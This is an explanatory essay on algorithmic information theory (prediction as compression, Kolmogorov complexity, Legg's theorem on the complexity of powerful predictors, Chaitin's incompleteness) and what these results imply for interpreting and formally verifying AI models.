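# How complex capable predictors must be, and what that means for explaining them

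## Prediction, description length and what counts as an explanation

A predictor is a program or trained model that takes the sequence so far and outputs the next symbol, or a probability for each symbol that could come next. A large language model is a predictor because it outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Several theorems show that a predictor that can predict many kinds of data well cannot be simple. Some measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions, and others by the number of operations in a network that computes them.

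These results matter for mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and internal activations to work out the steps by which it computes its outputs. They want an account of those steps that a person can read. If a capable model cannot be simple, there may be no such account. Whether that follows depends on what "simple" and "account" mean, and most of the tools for settling that come from information theory.

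### Prediction and compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver share the same predictor, and the sender wants to transmit a string of letters in as few bits as possible. Say the predictor gives A probability 1/2, B probability 1/4, and C and D probability 1/8 each. The sender can use the codeword 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one stops. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. In general, an outcome with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. Better prediction lets the sender use fewer bits on average. If the letters occur with these frequencies, the code uses an average of 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits for a code that ignores frequencies.

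Real probabilities are rarely powers of two. Arithmetic coding gets around this by coding the whole sequence at once. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a slice as wide as its probability. It then moves into the slice of the letter that occurred, divides that slice in the same way for the second letter, and so on. The width of the final interval equals the product of all the probabilities, and the sender transmits a binary number that identifies that interval. With exact arithmetic, the message exceeds the sum of the −log₂ *p* terms by less than two bits, however long the sequence is.

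Developers minimise that same sum, called log loss or cross-entropy, when they train a language model. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, conclude that current training amounts to maximising compression. They also used the equivalence in reverse to turn the file compressor gzip into a predictor. They appended each candidate symbol to the text, measured how many bits the compressed file grew by, and converted that growth into a probability, so that a symbol adding 3 bits gets probability 1/8. As a compressor, the language model Chinchilla 70B reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. The 8.3% leaves out the size of Chinchilla itself.

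### The shortest program

A compressor exploits only the regularities it was built or trained to exploit. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that does not require choosing a compressor in advance. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and halts.

Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and it compresses to roughly 7,200 bits. Most strings are like the second, because there are far fewer short programs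 than strings. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

Predictors are functions, and the definition of complexity for strings extends to them. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) gives the standard version, in which the complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Anyone can run a Python program in LISP by putting a Python interpreter, written in LISP, in front of it. So for any string, the shortest LISP program is longer than the shortest Python program by at most the length of that interpreter. The constant becomes negligible as strings get longer, but it can matter a great deal for a particular string, as Sterkenburg (2026) stresses in *Solomonoff Induction*, because someone who picks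 the language after seeing the string can make the difference as large as they like. A programming language might contain a one-symbol command that stands for all the weights of some language model, which would make the model trivially simple in that language. A claim that an individual model is complex therefore needs a language fixed beforehand, preferably an ordinary one.

No program computes K. Suppose one did, and that it was a million bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds two million bits. This is a contradiction, because a program of little more than a million bits would have printed a string that needs more than two million. Upper bounds are easier to find, since the length of any program that prints *x* is an upper bound on K(*x*). One can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest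 that has printed *x* so far. Its length eventually reaches K(*x*), but in general there is no way to tell when it has.

### Models that pay for themselves

Statisticians who want something they can calculate use the minimum description length principle (MDL). In its simplest form, the best hypothesis *H* for data *D* is the one that minimises L(*H*) + L(*D*|*H*), the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to state the data using it. For the string with four times as many 0s as 1s, the hypothesis "each bit is 1 with probability 0.20" takes about 7 bits to state, enough to give a frequency to the nearest hundredth, and the data then take about 7,200 more. A hypothesis that lists the whole string leaves no data to state but takes 10,000 bits itself, so the frequency hypothesis is better under MDL.

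By the same accounting, Chinchilla is far too large a model for one gigabyte of Wikipedia. Its 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, and when Delétang and colleagues added them to the compressed text, the total was 14,008.3% of the original size. They estimate that such a model would have to compress terabytes of data or more before it saved as much space as its weights take up.

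Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor in 1964. It averages the forecasts of every predictor that can be programmed, gives one whose program is ℓ bits long a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, and shifts weight towards those that have predicted well. On any sequence, however long, its total log loss exceeds that of any of these predictors by at most the length of that predictor's program in bits. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it learns every computable sequence and no computable predictor can do that. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence in which every bit is one to which the predictor gave probability one half or less, so the predictor never learns it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff's method essentially solves the problem of induction, and that even classification and regression reduce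 to predicting sequences. Sterkenburg doubts that the method can guide practice, because with a suitable choice of programming language any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it.

### Three sizes of one model

People who call a model "large" are usually referring to the size of its stored weights. Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's model with 405 billion weights, takes up 811.71 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, compressed it to 551.22 gigabytes without changing a single bit of its outputs. The number format uses 8 of the 16 bits for the exponent, which sets a weight's rough magnitude. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur, and some are far more common than others, so an exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information on average. Giving the common exponents shorter codewords was enough to achieve this reduction.

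This method still reproduces every weight. The shortest program for the same function doesn't have to, because different weights can compute the same function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) covers the simplest case, in which reordering the *d* hidden neurons of a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so *d*! arrangements of the weights are interchangeable. For 1,000 neurons, specifying one arrangement takes about 8,500 bits. Omitting them would save little in a network whose weights fill millions of bits, but they record only the order of the neurons in the file, which doesn't affect what the network computes.

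A training recipe can also specify a network in place of its weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a code in which sender and receiver share the network's design, its starting weights, the training procedure and the unlabelled inputs. The sender transmits only the labels, batch by batch, and the receiver retrains after each batch and ends up with the same network. If the receiver lacks the training data, the description length must include them, and for a large language model they usually take more space than the weights. The recipe is therefore shorter than the weights mainly when the dataset is small or the training program generates its own data.

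A model's stored size, plus the length of the fixed code that runs its weights, is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. That program could be far shorter. A file size of 551 gigabytes doesn't rule out an equivalent program that fits on a page.

The number of operations needed to run a model is a different quantity again. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), uses only 49 billion per token, because it routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. At roughly one multiplication and one addition per active weight, that makes about 100 billion operations per token. Either storage or computation can be large while the other is small. A lookup table with a billion entries takes a lot of storage but almost no computation per answer, while a short program for the digits of π can run indefinitely.

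Theorists often measure computational work by circuit size, the number of elementary operations in a fixed network that computes a function. (Interpretability researchers use "circuit" for a part of a model that performs a recognisable task.) A small circuit always has a short description, since one can list its operations and how they connect. A proof that a function has no short program therefore also shows that it has no small circuit. But some functions with short programs may need huge circuits, so proving that a function has no small circuit doesn't rule out a short program.

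### Complete and partial explanations

A complete explanation of a model is a description that lets us compute the model's output for any input. The weights, together with instructions for running them, meet this definition, so an explanation can be complete without giving much insight. A partial explanation covers only some inputs, behaviours or components, or covers everything with some error.

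The difference in length can be large. Suppose a model answers yes or no to 10,000 questions, and its answers follow no pattern except that four in five are "no". A complete explanation takes about 7,200 bits. The explanation "it says no" takes a few characters and is right 8,000 times. If the model also answered a million arithmetic questions correctly, a one-line rule would account for all of those answers. The patternless answers would then make up less than 1% of the model's behaviour but nearly all of its complexity.

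For trained models, the trade-off between a description's length and what it captures is cruder. Engineers routinely round 16-bit weights to 8 bits, which halves the file and changes the outputs. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which such rounding lowered a small reasoning model's average score from 48.82% to 44.29%. The rounded copy approximately describes the original on all inputs, but it is no easier to read. An explanation can instead cover a single component. Some language models, for example, contain induction heads, parts that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. That sentence describes the mechanism but leaves nearly everything else about the model unexplained.

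Explaining one output is a separate task from explaining the model. Someone refused a loan by an automated system wants to know why this application failed and does not need the rule for every possible applicant. The complexity of the whole function does not set a minimum length for such an answer, since the program "print *refused*" reproduces the output in full. But that program is worthless as an explanation because it lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does or how it does it. It gets the one output right but has no connection to the steps that produced it. A log of every operation would record those steps, but for a single token from DeepSeek-V4-Pro it would have about 100 billion entries.

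### Short does not mean intelligible

An explanation has to be short enough for people to read and remember, but a short description may not help them at all. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive, and the complete rule fits in two sentences. The rule produces gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, and many other objects that interact in regular ways. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, uses the game as an example. Someone with unlimited computing power can simulate the grid from the rule and needs nothing more. Anyone else does better to learn the kinds of objects and how they behave, so the explanation they can use takes longer to write down than the rule.

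Pseudorandom generators are a more extreme example. A short program and a short random seed produce a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses, if cryptographers' assumptions hold. The program and seed are a short description of the string, but nobody can feasibly find them from the output alone, and someone who has them can do little except run the program. More generally, the shortest program for anything has no room for redundancy, and much of what makes a text easy to follow is redundant, such as examples, descriptive names and repetition of important points.

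A complete explanation precise enough for a machine to follow is itself a program for the model's function, so it must be at least as long as the function's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant that depends on the language. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that powerful predictors must be complex, which means that complete explanations of them must be long. Partial explanations and explanations of single outputs are not programs for the whole function, so any limit on them needs a separate argument.

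## Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex

Solomonoff's ideal predictor learns every computable sequence and has a one-line definition, but no computer can run it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no method that computers can run could be nearly as general and still be simple. Shane Legg was then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA and later co-founded DeepMind. His proof is short, but working out which predictors and data it applies to takes longer.

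### Learning to predict

Legg considers only computable infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, which are those that some program can print bit by bit forever. The complexity K(ω) of a sequence ω is the length of the shortest such program. Legg defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of bits, halts, and outputs one bit as its prediction of the next.

A predictor *p* *learns to predict* a sequence if it makes no errors after some finite point, meaning that there is a number *m* such that *p*(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every *n* ≥ *m*. This standard is very lenient. The last error may come after a trillion bits, nobody needs to know when it has happened, and the predictor may use unlimited time and memory. This leniency strengthens negative results, because a predictor that fails this standard also fails any stricter one, but it weakens positive results, because a predictor that "learns"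 a sequence may be useless in practice.

Any single computable sequence has a predictor about as short as the program that prints it. The predictor counts the bits so far, runs the program until it has printed one more bit than that, and outputs the last bit. It never makes an error, but it uses only the length of its input. Prediction becomes harder when one predictor has to handle many sequences.

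### Flipping the predictions

For every predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. The first bit of the sequence is the opposite of the predictor's output on the empty string, the second is the opposite of its output on that first bit, and so on, so that xₙ₊₁ = 1 − *p*(x₁…xₙ) for every *n*. The sequence is computable because the predictor always halts, so a program can run it and flip each output.

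One predictor repeats the last bit, and outputs 0 when there is no last bit. Its flipped sequence therefore starts with 1. The predictor then outputs 1, so the second bit is 0, after which it outputs 0, so the third bit is 1. The result is the simple alternating sequence 101010…, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. A programmer can fix this failure, but the improved predictor has its own flipped sequence. In each case below, the predictor outputs 0 when it has too few bits to apply its rule.

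| Predictor | Sequences it learns | Sequence it always gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the last bit | Those that end in all 0s or all 1s | 101010… |
| Output the opposite of the last bit | Those that end by alternating | 111111… |
| Repeat the bit before last | All of the above | 11001100… |

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. As Sterkenburg reconstructs it, Putnam showed that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern. The argument also applies to predictors that output probabilities, which do no better than coin tossing on a sequence constructed against them. Legg notes that it still works if the predictor makes random choices, because a program can estimate the predictor's probabilities by simulation as accurately as necessary. Sterkenburg concludes that every computable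 learning method, deep neural networks included, needs assumptions that suit some data and not others.

Legg added a bound on the complexity of the sequence ω that defeats the predictor *p*. A program can print ω by running *p* on the bits so far, flipping its output, printing the result and repeating. The instructions for these steps take *c* bits, and *c* is the same for every predictor. So K(ω) ≤ K(*p*) + *c*, where K(*p*) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as *p*. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence.

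### How long a powerful predictor must be

Suppose *p* learns every sequence of complexity at most *n*. It doesn't learn its own flipped sequence, so that sequence must have complexity greater than *n*. But the flipped sequence has complexity at most K(*p*) + *c*, so K(*p*) > *n* − *c*, which is the main theorem. If the flipping instructions take 1,000 bits in some programming language, a predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of up to a million bits must be more than 999,000 bits long.

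Legg also showed that this bound is nearly the best possible, by constructing a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits that learns all these sequences. Such a predictor can't simply run every program of up to *n* bits, discard those that disagree with the data, and predict using the first one that remains, because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. No general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow, so the predictor might wait forever.

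Legg gets around this by building into the predictor the number *h* of programs of up to *n* bits that go on printing forever. To predict bit *k* + 1, the predictor runs all the programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have printed *k* + 1 bits. At first, some of those *h* may be programs that will stall later, and the predictions may be wrong. Each program that stalls does so after a finite number of bits, so beyond some point the *h* programs are exactly the ones that print forever. There are finitely many of these, and every one that prints a different sequence from the data eventually disagrees with it and is ruled out.

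Since *h* is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, the predictor can store it in about *n* + 1 bits, plus roughly 2 log₂(*n* + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. If *n* is a million, the total is about 1,000,041 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the code.

Almost the whole length of this predictor is the number *h*. It contains no library of patterns and no facts about any particular sequence, only a count that determines when to stop waiting. Nor can a programmer compress the count by much, because a much shorter description of *h* would produce a shorter predictor than the theorem allows. This matters for the question of explanation. A few sentences are enough to explain how the predictor works, yet a complete explanation has to include a number a million bits long. (Legg also proved that, for large enough *n*, no given formal system can prove of any particular predictor that it learns all these sequences.)

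### Complex sequences that simple predictors learn

The theorem applies to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. A predictor can still learn particular sequences far more complex than itself. For example, suppose a sequence starts with a gigabyte of coin tosses and continues with 0s forever. The shortest program for this sequence is about 8 billion bits long, since it has to contain the coin tosses. The predictor that always outputs 0 gets about half of the first 8 billion bits wrong and then never makes another error.

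The part that the predictor gets right in this example is trivial, but that isn't true of Legg's other example, a random block repeated forever. If the block is a gigabyte long, the sequence remains complex however late one starts reading it. A few lines of code can still learn it by finding the shortest block whose repetition fits all the bits so far and continuing the repetition. The predictor makes its last error soon after the block starts to repeat. The same code learns every repeating sequence.

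Legg therefore defines a second measure of a sequence's complexity, the length of the shortest predictor that learns it. This is never more than a constant above K(ω), and for both of the examples above it is tiny. For some sequences, though, the two measures nearly coincide. For every *n*, Legg constructs a sequence of complexity about *n* that no predictor shorter than *n* bits can learn. He starts with a "meta-predictor" that always copies whichever predictor shorter than *n* bits has made the fewest errors so far. The sequence is the meta-predictor's output with every bit flipped, so at each step the predictor with the best record makes another error. Since there are finitely many predictors, the lowest error count keeps rising, so all of them make infinitely many errors.

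Sequences like this take an extraordinarily long time to compute. Legg proved that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence that some program can print quickly enough, meaning that from some point on the *n*th bit appears in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After *n* bits of data, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It keeps those that have printed at least *n* + 1 bits and match the data, then predicts the next bit of the first one in a fixed order, with shorter programs first. Once *n* is large enough, a correct program is among the candidates, and the data eventually rule out any wrong ones ahead of it. The predictor needs no built-in count because it stops each program at the step limit.

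The predictor's length stays the same even if the sequence's shortest program is a trillion bits long. The limit of 2ⁿ steps exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe by the 300th bit, and Legg points out that an even faster-growing limit, such as 2^(2ⁿ), would also work. Generating a sequence that requires a long predictor must exceed any such limit again and again, so nobody could produce much of it in practice. The length of the predictor's program is therefore no obstacle to learning, in Legg's sense, data that a real computer could produce.

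### Counting computing time

Legg also remarks that his argument still holds if the measure of complexity counts computing time as well as program length. A short program can learn everything anyone could feasibly compute, but it is so slow that it is extremely complex by this measure. To make one prediction after only 100 bits of data, it has to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 10²⁵ times the age of the universe to finish.

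The flipping argument still applies because flipping a bit takes almost no time. A predictor that is *L* bits long and takes *T* steps per prediction fails on a sequence whose program is only slightly longer than *L* bits and takes slightly more than *T* steps per bit. The short, slow predictor also fails on its flipped sequence. That sequence has a short program, but no program can print it within the 2ⁿ limit, because the predictor would learn any sequence that a program could print within that limit.

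Suppose a predictor must learn every sequence that a program of up to *n* bits can print at *T* steps per bit. If it runs slightly faster than *T* steps per prediction, it must be about *n* bits long, because otherwise one of those programs could run the predictor and print the opposite of each prediction. A predictor that can take much longer can be short, because it can try all of the roughly 2ⁿ⁺¹ candidate programs, but this is far too slow to be useful even for *n* = 1,000. Language models have to produce each token in a fraction of a second, so this time-limited version of the theorem is closer to their situation than the original, though it still requires the predictor to learn every sequence in the class.

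Legg's definition leaves out the number of errors a predictor makes before it finishes learning, which also matters in practice. He suggested restricting both the programs that generate the data and the predictors, and studying how quickly the predictors learn, which he expected to be much harder to analyse. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) sets his theorem beside results that do limit the total error. These concern Bayesian learners, which weight hypotheses as Solomonoff's predictor does. If the true hypothesis is one of those considered, a learner that averages over all of them has an expected total error no greater than the length of the true hypothesis's description. The guarantee is far weaker for a learner that follows only the most probable hypothesis. If the true hypothesis has a 20-bit description, and so a starting weight of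 2⁻²⁰, the limits on total error are about 14 for the first learner and 22 million for the second, in the same units. These guarantees don't contradict Legg's theorem, because a Bayesian learner that considers every computable hypothesis is not itself computable.

### "By being that complex yourself"

In 2025, participants on the online forum LessWrong discussed whether capable AI systems must be inscrutable. One commenter cited Legg's paper for the claim that computable learners can predict or act on complex sequences only "by being that complex yourself". The commenter inferred that AI systems will inevitably become more complicated as they improve, and that their learned parts will become harder to interpret.

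Taken literally, the claim is false. The gigabyte that repeats forever is a counterexample, because a few lines of code can learn to predict it. The theorem requires a predictor to be complex only if it learns *all* sequences up to a given complexity, and in practice nobody could compute the sequences that make a complex predictor necessary. The commenter is right to include acting along with predicting, though. Legg argues that his results extend to reinforcement learners, which choose actions to maximise future reward, because they must predict which actions will bring reward.

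If a predictor is about to predict a random gigabyte without error, its program and memory together must already contain that gigabyte in some form, because someone could feed the predictor its own outputs and read off the gigabyte in advance. For the repeating sequence, the program is a few lines long, and the gigabyte is in memory because the predictor stored it after reading it. Legg's theorem sets a minimum for the length of the program, but not for how much the program stores as it learns.

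The commenter's conclusion, however, is about "the learned parts" of AI systems, and the flipping argument gives no minimum complexity for a language model's weights after training. It applies instead to the code that trains the model, which is a predictor in Legg's sense if it processes an endless stream of text and keeps updating the weights. If that code takes up 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, there is a sequence of complexity at most slightly more than 800,000 bits that it never learns. The complexity of the weights also depends on the stream, since the same code might produce weights with a very short description from a stream of 0s and weights that contain a great deal of information about books from a stream of books. Measuring that information requires a different quantity, such as the epiplexity that Finzi and colleagues propose.

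*Glass box learners want to be black box*, a 2025 LessWrong essay by Wyeth, describes the theorem more accurately, as a result about predictors that can learn sequences up to some complexity. Wyeth also distinguishes the learning algorithm from what it produces. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but expects it to modify itself as it learns until it looks like noise. Wyeth presents this as intuitive speculation, and Legg's theorem neither proves nor refutes it.

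Even where the theorem applies, a long program may still be intelligible. In another LessWrong exchange about Legg's result, a participant gave Wikipedia as an example. Its Kolmogorov complexity is high, and nobody can keep all of it in mind, but people use it easily because they can find and read one article without the others. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information something contains, regardless of how well it is organised.

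### A language model that learns from its context

Wyeth has a better argument for applying Legg's theorem to trained models. Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, but the model can still adapt to the text in its context. For instance, if the prompt contains a few examples of an invented cipher, the model may decode the next message correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Wyeth notes that people often compare it to Solomonoff's method. The learner in this case is the trained model rather than the short training program. Wyeth calls the trained model "a highly complicated object", and its weights are part of the program whose length Legg's theorem bounds.

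The losslessly compressed weights of Llama-3.1-405B take up 551 gigabytes, or about 4.4 trillion bits. We can construct a sequence that Llama never learns to predict by always choosing a next token other than the one it ranks first. A program that generates this sequence needs only the compressed weights and a short piece of code, so the sequence has a complexity of at most about 4.4 trillion bits. This puts an upper limit on what Llama can learn, given its size. A limit on explanations would have to be a lower limit on the size of any program equivalent to Llama, given what it can learn.

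Legg's theorem provides such a lower limit only if the model learns every sequence up to some complexity *n*. A model that reads a fixed number of recent tokens, its context window, fails this condition for all but very small *n*. One sequence it can't learn is 1 0 1 00 1 000 1 0000…, in which each run of 0s is one longer than the last, though a program of a line or two can print it. Once the runs are longer than the window, every run has points where the window contains only 0s, and the model makes the same prediction at each of them. Predicting 0 misses the 1 at the end of the run, and predicting 1 is wrong whenever another 0 follows. Either way, the model makes infinitely many errors, even if its window holds a million tokens.

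Such a model can learn only sequences that eventually repeat. There are finitely many possible windows, so some window must occur twice after the model stops making errors. Whatever followed that window the first time must then follow it again, so the sequence repeats from there on. Legg's lower limit on the model's complexity is therefore at most the length of the program for the growing runs of 0s, minus the constant *c*. This difference may well be negative.

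A model that can save notes to a file and read them later doesn't face the same obstacle, because its memory can grow with the sequence. For example, it could keep a count of the 0s. To apply the theorem to it, developers would still have to show that the model, together with its files, learns every sequence up to a large *n*. Success on many practical tasks doesn't show this, because those tasks are a small selection of the sequences that short programs can print.

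What a trained model has memorised can show more directly that it is complex. Suppose a model has memorised a million random digits from its training data and recites them after a short prompt. Anyone with a complete explanation of the model could use it and the prompt to compute those digits, so the explanation must be at least about 3.3 million bits long, minus the length of the prompt and a constant. This argument relies on what the model has stored, which Legg's theorem doesn't measure, and it applies even if the model predicts nothing else well.

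## What cannot be proved about complex predictors

The minimum length for a complete explanation of a model that has memorised a million random digits holds only if the digits cannot be described much more briefly. If they came from rolls of a fair ten-sided die, the chance that a program at least 100 bits shorter prints them is less than one in 10²⁹. We can therefore be practically certain that the digits are complex, but nobody can prove it. Some proofs about powerful predictors face the same obstacle.

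### Searching for a proof

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check whether a proof is valid. A program can therefore list every valid proof by going through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and keeping those that pass the check. The system is sound if everything provable in it is true.

In the early 1970s, Chaitin showed that every sound formal system has a limit *L* such that no proof in the system establishes K(*x*) > *L* for any particular string *x*. Suppose a 5,000-bit program can search the system's proofs for one showing that some string's complexity exceeds a given number, and then print that string. Setting the number to 10,000 adds about 14 bits. If such a proof existed, this program of about 5,014 bits would print a string that no program of 10,000 bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so no such proof exists,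 and the program searches forever.

Nearly all strings of a million bits have a complexity close to a million, but no proof in the system can show this for any particular string. In *From Philosophy to Program Size* (2003), Chaitin compares his argument to the paradox of the first uninteresting number, which is interesting because it comes first. He defines an uninteresting number as one with no description shorter than itself. The first number that anyone could prove uninteresting would have a shorter description, because the instructions for finding that proof would describe it.

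The limit depends on how much information the axioms contain. Chaitin measures this in *Algorithmic information theory* (2007) by the length of the shortest program that generates all the theorems. With *N* bits of axioms, nobody can prove that a program is the shortest for its output if it is longer than *N* + *c* bits, where *c* is a constant. In the version of LISP that Chaitin designed for the purpose, *c* is 410 characters. One could add an axiom that a certain million-bit string is random, but the axioms would then contain those million bits.

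Finzi and colleagues put the limit for ordinary axioms at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, while frontier AI models contain terabytes of information. Work on Turing machines, which are abstract computers that follow a table of rules, suggests a similar scale. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) cites a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard set theory ZF. Its behaviour cannot be determined from ZF, and the machine's table of rules takes up about 17,000 bits, or two kilobytes.

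The argument also works for functions. If someone proved that no short program computes the same function as a certain model, a short search program could find the first such proof, copy the model out of it and run it, which would contradict the proof. So nobody can prove from ordinary axioms that a particular model's shortest equivalent program is longer than a few thousand bits, or a few hundred characters of text. A researcher who finds a complete explanation of a model may be able to prove it correct, but can't prove that no paragraph of code could replace the explanation.

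*Sophistication* measures the structure in a string and leaves out its random content. It describes the string as a typical member of some set and counts only the bits needed to specify the set. A string with high sophistication must also have high Kolmogorov complexity, so, as Finzi and colleagues point out, nobody can prove that a particular string has high sophistication either.

With a time limit, Chaitin's theorem no longer rules out a proof that every shorter program fails. Without one, a short program that is still running might yet produce the right output. If programs must finish within a set number of steps, one can in principle run every shorter program up to the limit and see that it fails, though this would take far too long in practice. Proving a lower bound on the size of a particular model's explanation therefore requires such a time limit, some other measure of size, or an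 assumption such as that the memorised digits are random.

### Powerful predictors that nobody can certify

Legg's main theorem shows that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of about *n*. A proof that a particular program learns all these sequences would therefore prove that the program is complex, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof once *n* is large.

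Legg makes the argument directly in his Theorem 7.1. A search program goes through the proofs of a formal system until it finds one showing that some program *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, and then prints *p*. The search program needs only a fixed number of bits plus roughly log₂ *n* bits to state *n*. For large *n*, it would therefore be a description of *p* much shorter than *n* bits. No such description exists, so the search cannot succeed. Every formal system thus has a threshold *m* such that, for *n* above *m*, it cannot be used to prove that any particular program learns all these sequences. (Legg states the theorem for consistent systems, but the proof also needs every provable statement of this kind to be true.) He estimates that for reasonable choices of system and programming language the threshold is of the order of 1,000 bits, the length of a program of about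 125 characters.

Predictors beyond the threshold exist, and mathematicians can write down a list that must contain one. Legg's construction depends on a single built-in count. For *n* = 2,000, the count has fewer than 2²⁰⁰¹ possible values, and each gives a candidate program. The candidate with the right value learns every sequence of complexity up to 2,000, but if the threshold is about 1,000, no proof can identify it.

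Legg concludes that extremely powerful predictors cannot be discovered mathematically, and that at some point their development must become mainly experimental. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which concerns proofs of one very demanding property. Experiments can't establish that property either, because a predictor may still make an error after any number of correct predictions. Other impressive properties are easy to prove. For example, Legg proves in a few lines that one short predictor learns every sequence that a program can print within his limit of 2ⁿ steps. The claim that a language model with a fixed context window learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 is false, as the growing runs of 0s show.

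### Verifying that an output is safe

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies Chaitin's argument to individual actions of AI systems. Hasan encodes each interaction as a string *x* made up of the input, the system's output and a formal policy. For a self-driving car, these might be the scene around it, the chosen manoeuvre and a rule about stopping distances. The string is compliant if the output satisfies the policy on that input. A verifier is a sound formal system together with a program that checks proofs in it.

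Hasan assumes that, for some constant *d* and infinitely many lengths *m*, at least 2^(*m*−*d*) of the 2^*m* strings of length *m* are compliant. Fewer than 2^(*m*−*d*) strings have complexity below *m* − *d*, so some compliant strings are at least that complex. Hasan's main theorem is that, for any fixed verifier and large enough *n*, there is no proof of the statement "*x* is compliant and K(*x*) > *n*" for any particular *x*. Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above any given complexity.

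The theorem is correct, but the inference doesn't follow from it. The theorem would still hold if any other property replaced compliance, because Chaitin's theorem alone makes the second half of the combined statement unprovable. A verifier only needs to prove the first half, that the string complies. Suppose the policy is that the car's commanded speed must not exceed 50 km/h, and half of all possible commands comply. Hasan's assumption then holds, and some compliant strings contain camera images of very high complexity. A checker that reads only the speed certifies all of them.

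Some policies have no verifier that is both sound and complete. For example, if a policy requires the output to be a program that runs forever, Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that every sound verifier misses some compliant programs. Those programs need not be complex. If ZF is consistent, the 748-state machine runs forever, but nobody can prove in ZF that it does.

Hasan recommends a proof-carrying approach, in which the system attaches to each output a proof that the output complies, and the recipient only checks the proof. This helps in practice because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and cryptographers have developed proofs that are very quick to check. But it doesn't extend what a formal system can certify, because a verifier with unlimited time could list all of that formal system's proofs and eventually find the attached one itself.

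The approach also makes safety depend on the program that checks the proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed Lean, a widely used proof checker. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the supposed disproof exploited a bug in Lean's core, and the developers posted a fix an hour after the bug was reported to them. The bug allowed a malicious program to obtain a proof of any statement, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). A separate checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that one file could exploit both the Lean bug and a different bug in nanoda.

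### Proofs about one model

Interpretability researchers usually want to establish a particular property of a particular model, which doesn't require a single method that certifies every true statement about every model. The model's complexity need not matter. For example, the last step of a standard language model turns a list of scores into probabilities by making each score positive and dividing by the total. The probabilities therefore provably add up to 1 (apart from rounding) for every input, whatever the values of the model's billions of weights. Researchers have also proved more informative statements, such as minimum accuracies for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

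For a model with a fixed context window, every true statement about which token it ranks first for which input can in principle be proved by running the model on every possible input, because there are finitely many. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ inputs of just 20 tokens. The obstacle is the amount of computation a proof would take, which Chaitin's and Legg's theorems don't address. Those theorems become relevant when a model can write and read notes without limit, because some true statements about what it will eventually do may then have no proof.

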